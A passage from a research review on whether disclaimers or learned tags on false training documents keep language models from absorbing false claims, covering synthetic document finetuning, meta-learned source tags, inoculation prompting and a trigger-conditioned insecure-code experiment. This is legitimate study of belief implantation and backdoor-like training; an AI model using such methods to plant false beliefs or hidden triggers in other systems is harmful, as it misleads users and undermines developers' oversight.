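Penman then asked each model questions about the claim (five in the long runs) and used another model to sort the answers into those that accepted the claim, those that treated it as false, and those that were incoherent. A further category matters only for Penman's own method. Answers that added to the story, such as by making up opening hours for the dentist's practice, counted as accepting the claim. The table gives the share of answers that treated the claim as false, with 95% intervals.

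| Test set | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheeran | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Dentist | 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Novelists | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| Mixed inventions | 0.07 ± 0.02 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

The right-hand column averages about 0.09, when it would be close to 1 if the labels had worked. That is lower than the 0.15 for models trained without labels, but most of the difference comes from the dentist, where the unlabelled result is very uncertain, so it doesn't show that labels make things worse. The labels seem to have helped only on the mixed inventions, by about five answers in a hundred.

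An answer can fall in the "false" category even if the model didn't learn a label. Qwen3-8B presumably knew before training that Sheeran is a singer and that somebody else won the race, which would explain why 22% of answers rejected the claim with or without labels. It couldn't have known anything about the dentist, but 30% of answers in the unlabelled runs still treated him as unreal, perhaps because the model sometimes replied that it knew of no such person. Incoherent answers also lower the score, so a score of 0.01 doesn't mean that the model asserted the claim the other 99% of the time.

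These are also small samples. The long runs test two claims on one model. Their scores average the last 13 checks made during training, which aren't independent because they come from the same runs and use the same five questions. The intervals cover variation from the order of the training documents, but not from other claims or other wordings of the disclaimer. GPT-5.5 judged the answers in the long runs, using a separate rubric for each question, while the unmodified Qwen3-8B judged those about the novelists and mixed inventions. I expect Qwen3-8B, the weaker judge, made more mistakes, though probably not enough to hide the effect of a label that worked well.

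Penman also tracked the answers during the long runs. Both models' answers began neutral, much like those of the original Qwen3-8B, and shifted towards affirming the false claims as the models saw more of the false documents. The labels did little to slow this shift.

Disclaimers weakened belief in the egregious claims that Slocum and colleagues tested, but not in the claim that Sheeran won an Olympic sprint, which also seems egregious for a pop star. The difference may be that most of their egregious claims contradict things a model has read thousands of times, such as the law of gravity or the map of New Zealand, while the Sheeran claim contradicts the result of one race. It may behave more like their false reports of recent events, where disclaimers didn't weaken belief either. This explanation is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in model size and scoring.

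Penman's short runs make it less likely that disclaimers fail only when there are tens of thousands of documents. These runs used six short texts per novelist, far fewer than 40,000 documents, and the labels still had almost no effect. This isn't a clean test, because Penman used a learning rate ten times higher in the short runs than in the long ones, and the models had accepted nearly all the unlabelled inventions by the end.

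### Denying the claim in the sentence itself

A developer could write "The Ostermere clock does not run eleven minutes fast" instead of putting a header on an article that asserts the claim. One reason to expect this to work better is that training on the denial makes "does not" more probable after "the clock". With a header, every sentence about the clock is still an example of asserting that it runs fast.

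Neither Slocum and colleagues nor Penman compared the two forms, and the other evidence is thin. Some of it comes from *This is not a Dataset*, which used about 268,500 sentences to train models to judge whether a sentence is true. Models trained only on affirmative sentences judged new affirmative sentences well but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. Training on a single sentence pattern didn't carry over to all the others. So a model that learns a denial in one wording might fail to apply it to a question worded differently. But these models were trained to judge sentences, which is different from learning facts from them.

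*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* is more relevant, but it tested the reverse case, training on documents that asserted a false claim. Afterward, truth probes tended to rate the claim's negation as less likely to be true. This happened for all three sets of training documents in a model with 3 billion parameters, and fully for one set and partly for the other two in a model with 8 billion. A claim and its negation therefore seem to be linked in the weights to some extent. If the link works both ways, training on "the clock does not run fast" should lower a model's belief that it does, but the experiment didn't test this. The link may also be weak in models without later fine-tuning, since *Represented but misread* (2026) describes two such models whose internal truth signal ignored "not".

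A third option is to leave out the false claim and state what happened. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested this with Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action over the fires, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires.

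The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions of the same passages, or on neutral text, and repeated each condition three times. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Models trained on the misleading posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests. Models trained on the corrected versions made the claim in 3 of 36 answers, close to the 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text.

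A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages mentioned arrests for arson, 7 of 12 answers repeated the claim of arrests, even though the passages gave the correct number, 24. No answer claimed arrests when the passages mentioned only charges, even if the passages gave the wrong number. The models mostly learned the relationship the sentences asserted.

This is encouraging for corrections, though the models didn't learn them very accurately. After training on the corrected posts, half of the answers gave a wrong number of people charged, often 14. The corrections also replaced the false statements instead of labelling them. The result shows that a model can learn the right story from a rewritten sentence, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to keep the original document.

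*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes training on false claims paired with fact-checkers' corrections, so that a model learns to answer each claim with its correction. For example, the model would be trained to reply that the Ostermere clock doesn't run eleven minutes fast when a user asserts that it does. By contrast, when an article carries a disclaimer, the model is still trained to produce the article itself, including the false claim. This difference may matter more than how the denial is worded, but testing that would require the same claim in all three forms.

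### Answers and decisions

Penman's scores come from direct questions about the claim. Tian and Rizoiu tested how well answers to such questions predict decisions that depend on the claim indirectly. Their false statements carried no labels, so the experiment is about how to measure belief, but any test of a disclaimer has the same measurement problem.

Eight models were trained on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each chosen country. Matching control models were trained on true statements instead. The direct test compared the probabilities a model assigned to the true and false cities when completing a sentence about the country's capital.

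The indirect test is a guessing game in which a simple program has to pick the capital of France from eight city cards. The program sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among a given four of the eight cities. Every card has its own pattern of correct answers, and the program picks the card whose pattern best matches the model's replies. Any two patterns differ in four places, so one wrong reply can't change the result.

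On the direct test, the models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In the game, the program picked the false capital only 2.7–21.3% of the time, compared with 0.3–6.9% for the control models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the false capital in 99.4% of direct tests, but the program picked it in 2.8% of games.

Part of this gap arises because the game tolerates some wrong answers. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, leaned towards the false capital on 42% of the individual questions that could tell the two cities apart. Usually the model has to get at least three of the four such questions wrong before the program prefers the false card. If the four replies were independent, this would happen about 21% of the time, which matches the game's result almost exactly. But the fall from 100% on the direct test to 42% on a single question came when the task changed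 from completing a sentence to answering yes or no, and the program played no part in it.

The size of the gap probably also depends on the training text. Tian and Rizoiu repeated five short sentence templates and left hundreds of true statements about each capital in the training data. Slocum and colleagues used long, varied documents, and their models generally applied the false claims in later tasks. A claim learned from realistic articles may therefore affect more than a few per cent of decisions.

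A model can prefer the true capital when asked directly and still switch to the false one in a game. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 such games with the larger model. Two control models trained on the same true statements differed in this way in only about three games and one or two games, respectively.

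The probabilities help to explain this. In the cases that the smaller model still got right, the true capital's lead over the false one had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale, which is nearly a tie. A test that records only the preferred answer would miss almost all of that change, so a disclaimer could appear to have worked when it had only kept the true answer slightly ahead.

Measures that capture degrees of belief should be less prone to this. For 80 false facts placed in the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger compared their Jacobian lens readings with how often a model stuck to the fact after a user objected twice. The two measures agreed at least in direction. Words like "false" surfaced strongly in the original model, which stuck to the fact in 0.6% of conversations. Those words hardly surfaced in models trained to accept such facts, which stuck to them in 47–55%.

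In the bushfire experiment, a search for the number 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. Only 7 of the 15 answers that claimed arson arrests gave that figure, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. With further training, replies containing the exact number fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But when the researchers checked whether the reported number was above 50 or 100 (the true figure is 24), errors rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Some of these errors were not caused by the posts, because models trained on neutral text also made 68 of them.

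A developer who finds that a disclaimer has failed might try to repair the model by training it on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu did this with a model that had been trained on false capitals. Afterwards, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but the program using its yes-or-no answers picked the right card in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. Control models that had never been trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The repaired model's answers rarely led the program to the false capital, but they had become close to useless for finding the right card.

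The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones. The right card then came up in 82.7% of games after the repair, down from 88.8%, and some runs scored above the control models while others scored below. These results come from one small model with three runs per condition, and some other models lost the ability to play the game even when they had seen only true statements.

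## Experiments in which models learn what a tag means

Ordinary disclaimers did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues and by Penman. One reason may be that no other text in the training data showed that claims under such a header turn out to be wrong, so linking the header to falsehood would not have helped the model predict anything. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested what happens when the training data does contain such evidence. Their tags were random strings, so models could learn what the tags meant only from the training itself.

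### A reliable tag and an unreliable one

The researchers started with 4,000 famous people and six simple facts about each, such as occupation and nationality. They gave most of them an alias, another random string. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of short text. A definition consists of a tag, an alias and a name. A question-and-answer pair covers one of the six facts and refers to the person only by alias. Definitions and questions never appear together, so the model can connect them only through its weights.

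The procedure goes like this, with made-up letters for the tags:

1. In the first stage, the model trains on the definition "vkqzti xyz Cleopatra". It also trains on answers about xyz that are true of Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen. Whenever a definition begins with "vkqzti", the reliable tag, the answers fit the person it names.
2. In the same stage, the model trains on "wmbxor abc Socrates", but the answers about abc are false of Socrates. For example, they place abc in the UK. Whenever a definition begins with "wmbxor", the unreliable tag, the answers don't fit.
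3. In the second stage, the model trains only on new definitions, such as "vkqzti bgn Darwin" and "wmbxor qwe Curie". It sees no answers about bgn or qwe.
4. The researchers then ask what bgn and qwe did. They count "scientist" as correct for both, so a lower score for aliases like qwe means that the model made less use of their definitions.

The model answered more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about aliases with the other tag. The first stage had changed how the model learned from new text in the second. Researchers call this meta-learning, and some training methods aim for it explicitly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their result *implicit meta-learning* because they used only ordinary training. The second stage contained no questions, so favouring one tag over the other did not lower the training loss in that stage.

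They describe the differences as "small but significant". The effect held across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. When they asked the models directly for the name behind an alias, accuracy was lower overall but the gap between the tags was wider.

The losses on the two kinds of definition were almost identical. The model could apparently predict "Curie" after "wmbxor qwe" about as well as "Darwin" after "vkqzti bgn", but it was less likely to use the first association when answering a question. A developer who looked only at the training loss would not have noticed that the tags had any effect.

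### Limits of the effect

The unreliable tag didn't stop the model from learning what came after it. In the first stage, some aliases had questions but no definition. The model did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on these, so the false names must have influenced some of its answers, even though ignoring them would have lowered the loss. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the model linked each alias to the name simply because the two appeared side by side.

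The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size, partly because the task requires background knowledge. A model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that the answers about abc are wrong. The researchers also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and, weakly, in a tiny model they trained from scratch on number puzzles. They didn't test models close to the size of current commercial ones, where the effect might be considerably stronger.

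In a further experiment, the researchers made the tags less reliable. When each tag came with true and false definitions equally often, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions under the mostly reliable tag more than true ones under the mostly unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were true. A false definition under a trusted tag may therefore do more harm than it would with no tags at all.

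The researchers also tried all six orders of tag, alias and name, and found that the order mattered. When the alias came after the name, the model did very badly at naming the person behind an alias, and the tags made no difference. This resembles the failure that Lampinen and colleagues found with their fictional celebrities. When the tag came last, it had no clear effect on questions about the name and a weaker effect on questions about the person. This suggests that disclaimers at the end of a document may not work well, though a three-part definition is very different from an article.

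The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. The model was better at giving the names behind these aliases than behind those defined with the reliable tag, and the researchers don't know why. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag led to better results than the new one. In the two-stage test, the reliable tag may not have encouraged learning at all, but the unreliable tag still led to the worst results, which matters more for anyone designing a warning.

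### Weaker learning or selective recall

The tag might change what the model learns while training on the definition, or the model might store both reliable and unreliable definitions and later retrieve mainly the reliable ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for evidence of each explanation and note that both could be true.

To examine learning, they compared gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text determines how training on that text would change the weights. If a definition and a question about the same alias have similar gradients, training on the definition also makes the right answer more probable. The researchers measured this as

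alignment = average of cos(∇ definition, ∇ question and answer)

where cos is 1 for gradients that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. After the first stage, and before any training on the new definitions, alignment was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. So a training step on "vkqzti bgn Darwin" should do more to teach the model that bgn was a scientist than a step on "wmbxor qwe Curie" does for qwe. A different measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no such advantage, possibly because the gradients under the reliable tag were also larger.

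The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's activations while it answered questions about an alias. The classifier couldn't tell which tag had come with that alias's definition. It succeeded when the definitions put the alias before the tag, so the method works. When the tag comes first, as in the standard order, the model probably doesn't recall the tag along with the definition and then decide whether to use the definition. The unreliable tag seems to have weakened the link between alias and person without leaving a usable record that the link was doubtful.

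Neither explanation is complete. The researchers suspected that noise from training on small batches of text aligns the gradients, and the effect faded as they increased the batch size. But the model also got worse at the whole task, so the effect may have faded for another reason.

### Conflicting news sources

*Taken out of context* (2023) used a more natural tag, the name of a news source. The researchers invented 60 chatbots and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, on two conflicting descriptions of each, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions that matched one of the two accounts. The model could learn from these which source was usually right. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

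| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave the TechNews account |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When the sources were of equal quality, the model chose between them almost at random. When TechNews was right only three times in four, the model still followed it almost every time.

These figures don't necessarily show a stronger effect than the small differences that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, because the tests differ. GPT-3 had to choose between two accounts of the same chatbot, and a slight preference for one can produce a score near 100%. The model may well have stored the BusinessNews account too. It also only had to repeat a description. When the researchers asked the model to behave as the more reliable source described, their early results were inconclusive.

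*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers one explanation for both studies' results: the model infers how reliable a source is from evidence scattered across its training data. It could learn this way that a source of false text is unreliable only if the rest of the data contradicted that source often enough.

### Teaching a model to accept whatever a tag contains

Sutradhar and Roger also used many examples to teach their model to trust the "facts" tag. Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every claim. Their method, *prompt-conditioned SDF*, trains one model on documents about many claims, each preceded by its claim in a masked tag. The model should then accept a new claim when it appears in the tag.

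The recipe has four parts:

1. A language model writes about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to video games.
2. For each fact, language models write a few hundred documents that take it for granted.
3. Some documents follow a *true* fact in the tag, so that the tag doesn't become a sign that what follows is false.
4. The training data also includes ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag. The original model supplies the answers, which teach the new model to behave normally in these cases.

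To keep the false facts tied to the tag, models needed to train on ordinary requests as well as tagged documents. The requests gave them examples of how to answer without the tag. Models trained on the documents alone went along with false facts even when the prompt had no tag, at a rate of 0.56 with the lowest learning rate and 0.77 with the highest.

A model seems to learn what a tag means mainly by seeing it with many different contents. On simple questions about facts it had never trained on, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. This rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000, or about 0.1 for each tenfold increase beyond the first hundred. Every fact had 100 documents, so the larger runs also used far more text, but the amount of text alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In a separate test with only 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 500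 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

The model learned this meaning somewhat narrowly. After training on 100 facts, it accepted false claims from two public datasets without citing the prompt in about 16% of answers, compared with 54% for the researchers' own unseen facts. After 4,000 facts, the figures were 60% and 76%. The researchers' test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the model had evidently learned some patterns specific to that generator along with the tag.

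The trained models also became less sceptical of the system prompt in general, not just of text inside the tag. The researchers put false statements in the system prompt and used the Jacobian lens to count words like "false" and "wrong" among the ten words it ranked highest at each point. The average count fell from 1.46 in the original model to almost zero in the trained models for statements inside the tag, and from 1.74 to about 0.3 for statements without a tag.

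A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with about 90% of unseen facts after the same kind of training, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. It had learned to obey the tag rather than to treat its contents as knowledge. When a user argued against the fact, the smaller model's belief was also weaker than after ordinary SDF.

Sutradhar and Roger's method makes a tag change how a model uses a statement in its context. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a tag changes what a model learns from its training text, which is what a label on false training documents has to do. Sutradhar and Roger's results are therefore better evidence about how to teach a tag than about whether a taught warning would keep a model from learning false claims in training.

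### Source tags in pretraining

The most direct evidence from pretraining comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They trained small models from scratch on randomly generated biographies to find out how much useless text interferes with learning useful text. Because they had generated the facts, they knew how much information the text contained and could estimate how many bits a model stored per parameter.

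In one experiment, one training token in eight came from useful biographies, whose facts the model saw 100 times each. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. This junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. Putting one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. With the token and 300 repetitions, the model stored as much as it had from 100 repetitions without any junk. The model was never told what the token meant, but it could learn during training that the text after it was worth remembering.

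Allen-Zhu and Li report in a footnote that putting a special token on the *junk* works as well. They consider this impractical because bad text comes from too many websites to mark, but it is the version closest to a warning label. The experiment doesn't show whether such a label would keep junk out of the weights, because the junk facts were so rare that the model learned almost none of them anyway. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" here refers to how often a fact comes up, not whether it agrees with other text. A false claim repeated in thousands of articles would therefore count as useful.

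More recent studies have added tags to real web pages, but they measure general performance, not whether a model learned particular facts. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of tag. A model trained with each page's web address in front of it needed 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores do help, although combining them with addresses brought no further gain. A crude "good" or "bad" label may carry too little information to help a model.

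A model trained with tags can also do worse when they are missing. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the researchers put the website's name before each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, because models trained only on tagged pages did worse without the tags. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports a related problem in artificial languages, where a model that always gets the source from a tag becomes worse at inferring it from a short text. Users rarely supply such tags, so a developer would have to make sure the model still behaves well without them. Studies of harmfulness tags in pretraining face the same problem.

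### Taught tags and ordinary disclaimers

In the first stage of the main experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, each tag appeared with about 1,000 people, and the model trained on five answers about each person. This gave it roughly 5,000 pieces of evidence about whether to believe the tag. A disclaimer written for a single set of false documents comes with no such evidence. The model learned what the disclaimer's words mean in pretraining, but it may not apply that meaning while it learns from the documents.

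Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a small version of this comparison, skipping the first stage and replacing the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model learned the "is" definitions better when tested on the name behind an alias, but not when tested on the person's life. So a familiar negation had some effect without the first stage, but not on questions that required the model to use what it had learned.

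A tag with no taught meaning can still change when a model brings up what it has learned. Slocum and colleagues' recipe uses a masked prefix for this purpose, tying the claim to a string that users never type. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer explain that they dropped the prefix from their version because they wanted the model to use the claim more readily in other tasks.

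Nutter and colleagues measured the effect of such a prefix in Qwen3-14B, which they had trained to show a quirk called contextual optimism. The prefix hid much more of the quirk than it removed, both in a model that received the trained weight change from another version of itself and in a model trained directly. In the first model, the prefix cut the average score for showing the quirk from about 41 to 12. But on a test that supplies the beginning of the model's answer, the score for admitting the quirk fell only from 66 to 56, and multiplying the weight change by 1.5 raised the score for showing the quirk to 54. In the model trained directly, the same multiplication brought that score back only to 21, although the score for admitting the quirk hadn't fallen at all.

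To give the Ostermere header the kind of support that Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their tags, a developer would need many other articles with the same header, each making a different false claim, and separate text that gives the true answers. The model could then learn that other text contradicts claims under this header, and it might absorb less from the article about the clock, even if no other text mentioned the clock. Nobody has yet shown this with realistic documents. This support would also be harder to arrange for text that is dangerous but accurate, because other documents would tend to confirm the tagged text, and the model could learn that the tag marks reliable information.

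## Why a model can read a label and still learn the claim

Llama 3.3 70B recognised that Slocum and colleagues' labelled documents were false, but after training on them it still came to believe the more plausible claims. Both results are possible because training adjusts a model to predict the labelled text, and a model can do that well regardless of how it later answers a question without the label.

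### What the loss leaves open

We can show from the loss function alone that a model can read a label and still learn the claim. Suppose every training article about the Ostermere clock begins with the same header, L, followed by a body, b, and a user later asks a question, q.

1. The loss contains terms for p(L) and p(b | L). No other term concerns the clock.
2. The user's question comes without L, so the reply depends on p(answer | q). That probability isn't in the loss.
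3. Models that agree on p(b | L) can disagree on p(answer | q). One model might tell every user that the clock runs fast. Another might write this only below the header, and a third might reply that there is a false story about the clock. All three can have the same loss on the articles.
4. The loss therefore can't determine which of these models training produces. That depends on the starting weights, the training algorithm and the rest of the data.

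A training process's inductive bias is its tendency to reach one solution instead of another that fits the data equally well. The argument does not imply that this bias must favour belief.

Training can produce a model that shows a behaviour only when a marker is present. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger string in the prompt, and 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The model then gave harmful answers to other questions when the trigger was present, and normal answers otherwise. In that dataset, the model could predict which kind of code came next only from the trigger. A model doesn't need the Ostermere header to predict "eleven", because the words "Ostermere" and "clock" already make it likely.

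The contrast may not need to involve the claim itself. Sutradhar and Roger used ordinary requests to help keep false facts tied to their tag, and all the chat examples made up only 5.6% of the training rows. Slocum and colleagues mixed in far more ordinary text, but it was web pages, which look less like a user's question.

A label placed only after the body should do even less to stop the model learning the claim, because the model predicts the body with no label in its context. Training therefore directly raises the probability of the claim in unlabelled text.

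### A toy calculation

A very simple model shows why the bias might favour belief. Suppose the log-odds of "eleven", ln(p / (1 − p)), are a starting value plus a weight for each cue in the text. The articles contain four equally strong cues: the town's name, the word "clock", a mention of the time, and the header. All four are present whenever "eleven" occurs, so training raises their weights equally. The user's question contains three of them and gets three quarters of the increase:

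log-odds without the header = s₀ + ¾ (s₁ − s₀)

Here s₀ is the value before training and s₁ is the value under the header after training. If training raises the probability of a plausible claim from 1% to 99% under the header, the probability without the header rises to 91%. For an egregious claim that starts at 0.001% and also reaches 99% under the header, the probability without the header rises to only 64%.

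These numbers are invented, and a real network combines cues in much more complicated ways, but the toy model reproduces the main pattern in Slocum and colleagues' results: disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims but hardly affected belief in others. The model also implies that this protection wears off with further training. If training raises the egregious claim's probability to 99.9% with the header, its probability without the header rises to 91%.

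### Counting tokens

Penman suggests that the label may have less influence than the document because it has far fewer tokens. A 25-token label on a 500-token body makes up 4.8% of the tokens the model is trained to predict, and its share of the loss soon becomes much smaller. Once the model predicts each label token with 99.9% probability, the whole label adds about 0.025 to the total loss, while the body adds 750 if its tokens average 1.5 each.

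But longer labels failed too. The sample disclaimer Penman quotes has 66 words, or roughly 80 tokens. Two labels of that length, one before the text and one after, would supply 24% of the targets for a 500-token body and just over half for a 150-token paragraph. Penman's short runs used single paragraphs, and the labels still had almost no effect. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a disclaimer that listed a document's errors had little more effect than a single sentence.

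Some very short tags have large effects. Allen-Zhu and Li greatly reduced the damage from junk text by adding one token to each useful biography. Sutradhar and Roger masked their tag so that the model wasn't trained to predict it, but the tag still influenced what the model learned from the text below it. Predicting a label's tokens mostly teaches a model to write labels. The label changes what the model learns from the body only if the model uses it as context when predicting the body, and the label's share of the training targets doesn't measure that.

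### Other explanations

The table compares token share with five other explanations. Each cell gives a prediction and whether it holds.

| Explanation | Egregious claims | Instruction to pretend | Learned tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token share | Labels help no more than with plausible claims: wrong | Works no better than a disclaimer of similar length: wrong | Very short or masked tags do nothing: wrong |
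| Bias towards storing claims as true | Labels help more, because prior knowledge opposes the claim: mostly right | Fails, as disclaimers do: wrong | A distrusted tag weakens learning without stopping it: right |
| Training undoes solutions that respect the label | Labels work for longer: untested | Wears off: no sign of this | Wear off: no sign of this |
| A role absorbs the learning | No difference: wrong | Works: right in conversations, partly right in documents | No prediction, since random strings describe no role |
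| The prompt makes the text less surprising | Labels help more: mostly right | Works: right in conversations, partly right in documents | Work only if they change the loss on the text: wrong |
| Lack of practice | No difference: wrong | Works, if chat training counts as practice: right in conversations | Work once the model has learned them: right |

No explanation gets every column right, and some of them can be true together.

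### A bias towards storing claims as true

Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true. A plausible reason is that linking the clock to "eleven minutes fast" lowers the loss on every article, but also recording that the link is false doesn't improve predictions of the body. Storing a claim also doesn't require a large change to the weights. Slocum and colleagues produced strong belief with adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, when they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one. They didn't test whether a model needs a larger change to store a claim along with the fact that it is false.

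Prior knowledge can work against this bias. Across Slocum and colleagues' 24 false claims, the probability the original model gave the false answers predicted how well training implanted the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most measures, where 1 would be perfect prediction. These documents had no labels, but the result fits the idea that a slight weakening matters most for claims the model already finds improbable. Penman's Sheeran test is an exception, since its claim is outlandish but the labels made no difference.

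Models show a similar tendency when they read a claim in the prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Gemma and Qwen multiple-choice questions, along with a predictor's answer and the predictor's stated accuracy. With four options, an answer from a predictor that is right 25% of the time provides no information, and an answer from one that is right 0% of the time must be wrong. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases.

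*Represented but misread* gives a possible internal cause. In two models that had not been fine-tuned after pretraining, the truth signal was unaffected by "not" and apparently responded to whether a city and a country belonged together. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the models' *answers* about negated statements. The models in the disclaimer experiments had already had this kind of training, so this cause may matter less for them.

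The bias can't explain why the instruction to pretend worked in conversations. Citing the bias as an explanation also comes close to restating the result, unless researchers can measure it separately from the failure of labels.

### Solutions that further training undoes

Penman also reports that Mayne and colleagues found weights that make the model's answers agree with the label, but that these weights lie in an "unstable basin", a region of low loss that fine-tuning eventually leaves.

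The toy model has such a solution. If the header has all the added weight and the other three cues have none, the model fits the articles well and still answers the user's question as it did before training. But as long as any loss remains, each further step on the articles raises all four weights. The three cues in the question slowly regain their influence, and the model starts to answer with the claim again.

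Penman's labelled runs don't really test this, because they started from the ordinary model, which was neutral about the claim. A proper test would start from a model that already rejects the claim and train it further on the labelled articles.

The effects in the other experiments showed no sign of fading. The instruction to pretend still worked in conversations at the end of training. The tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught still made a difference after a second stage of training that gave no evidence of the tags' reliability. Longer training might have weakened either effect.

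### Roles and surprise

Slocum and colleagues explain the effect of the instruction to pretend as role-play. This explanation assumes that training changes a separate part of the model, but they didn't look for such a part.

Tan and colleagues offer another account, based on a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, they add a prompt that asks for an unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction made Spanish less surprising, which reduced the pressure on the model to change how it answers in general.

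*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as a difference between log-probabilities before training:

A = log p(response | prompt asking for the trait) − log p(response | neutral prompt)

The larger A is, the less the model has left to learn about the trait. In the toy model, if the probability of "eleven" is already 90% with a system prompt, training only has to raise it to 99%. The probability without the prompt then rises from 1% to about 6%, instead of 91%.

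A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) supports this account. Prompts that brought out an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to leave less of it afterwards. The effect doesn't seem to require a described role. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used an extra set of weights instead of a prompt to induce the unwanted trait during training, which also strongly suppressed it later.

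Ordinary disclaimers fit this account quite well. "The following is false" leads a model to expect a falsehood but doesn't help it predict "eleven", so most of the surprise remains. Disclaimers help more with egregious claims, possibly because such claims would be especially surprising without a warning.

However, the disclaimer that listed a document's errors also summarised the false account. That should have made the claim easy to predict, but the disclaimer did little to weaken belief outside the egregious group. An instruction to pretend, placed above the same kind of document with the same kind of summary, weakened belief in every group. Telling the model to go along with the claim apparently has an effect beyond making the claim easy to predict, which is evidence for the role explanation.

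Learned tags are a bigger problem for the surprise account, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' two tags had different effects even though the losses under them were almost identical.

The pretend result has another possible cause. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed training prompt, even an arbitrary one, can keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. In Slocum and colleagues' conversations, only the instruction to pretend was in the system prompt, so it differed from the disclaimers in position as well as meaning. A plain disclaimer in the system prompt would be a useful control. So would varying the wording of the instruction, since rephrasing reduced the effect in Riché and Warncke's experiments.

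A label's content probably matters as well as its position. When Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, prompts that described the bad behaviour prevented wider misbehaviour, but a meaningless string didn't, and neither did a prompt that talked about coding without mentioning the flaws. Other prompts could still bring the behaviour out afterwards, so a model trained to pretend may also have stored the false claim without showing it in ordinary answers.

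### Practice with labels

The loss in the second stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment did not favour either tag, so the first stage had evidently changed the model's inductive bias. Practice with the tags therefore best explains why learned tags work while new disclaimers mostly fail.

The researchers consider whether the model had learned to read the tags as "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". They call this an insightful interpretation but not a principled explanation, because it wouldn't have let them predict the result.

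Tan and colleagues found that earlier training can also make a prompt work as an inoculation. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." Then they trained it on capitalised Spanish under one of the two prompts. The "You are Bob." prompt limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, although the name itself doesn't mean anything about Spanish. The "You are Alice." prompt had a weaker effect on capitals.

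Training on ordinary web text seems to teach a model less about sources than one might hope. In Slocum and colleagues' documents, famous names made a claim no more convincing than invented names did, even though the model had presumably read a lot of text from good and bad sources. However, a famous name inside an article is a subtler signal than a tag at the start. Such training also doesn't explain why disclaimers help with egregious claims, so prior knowledge must still play a part.

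### The objection from narrow fine-tuning

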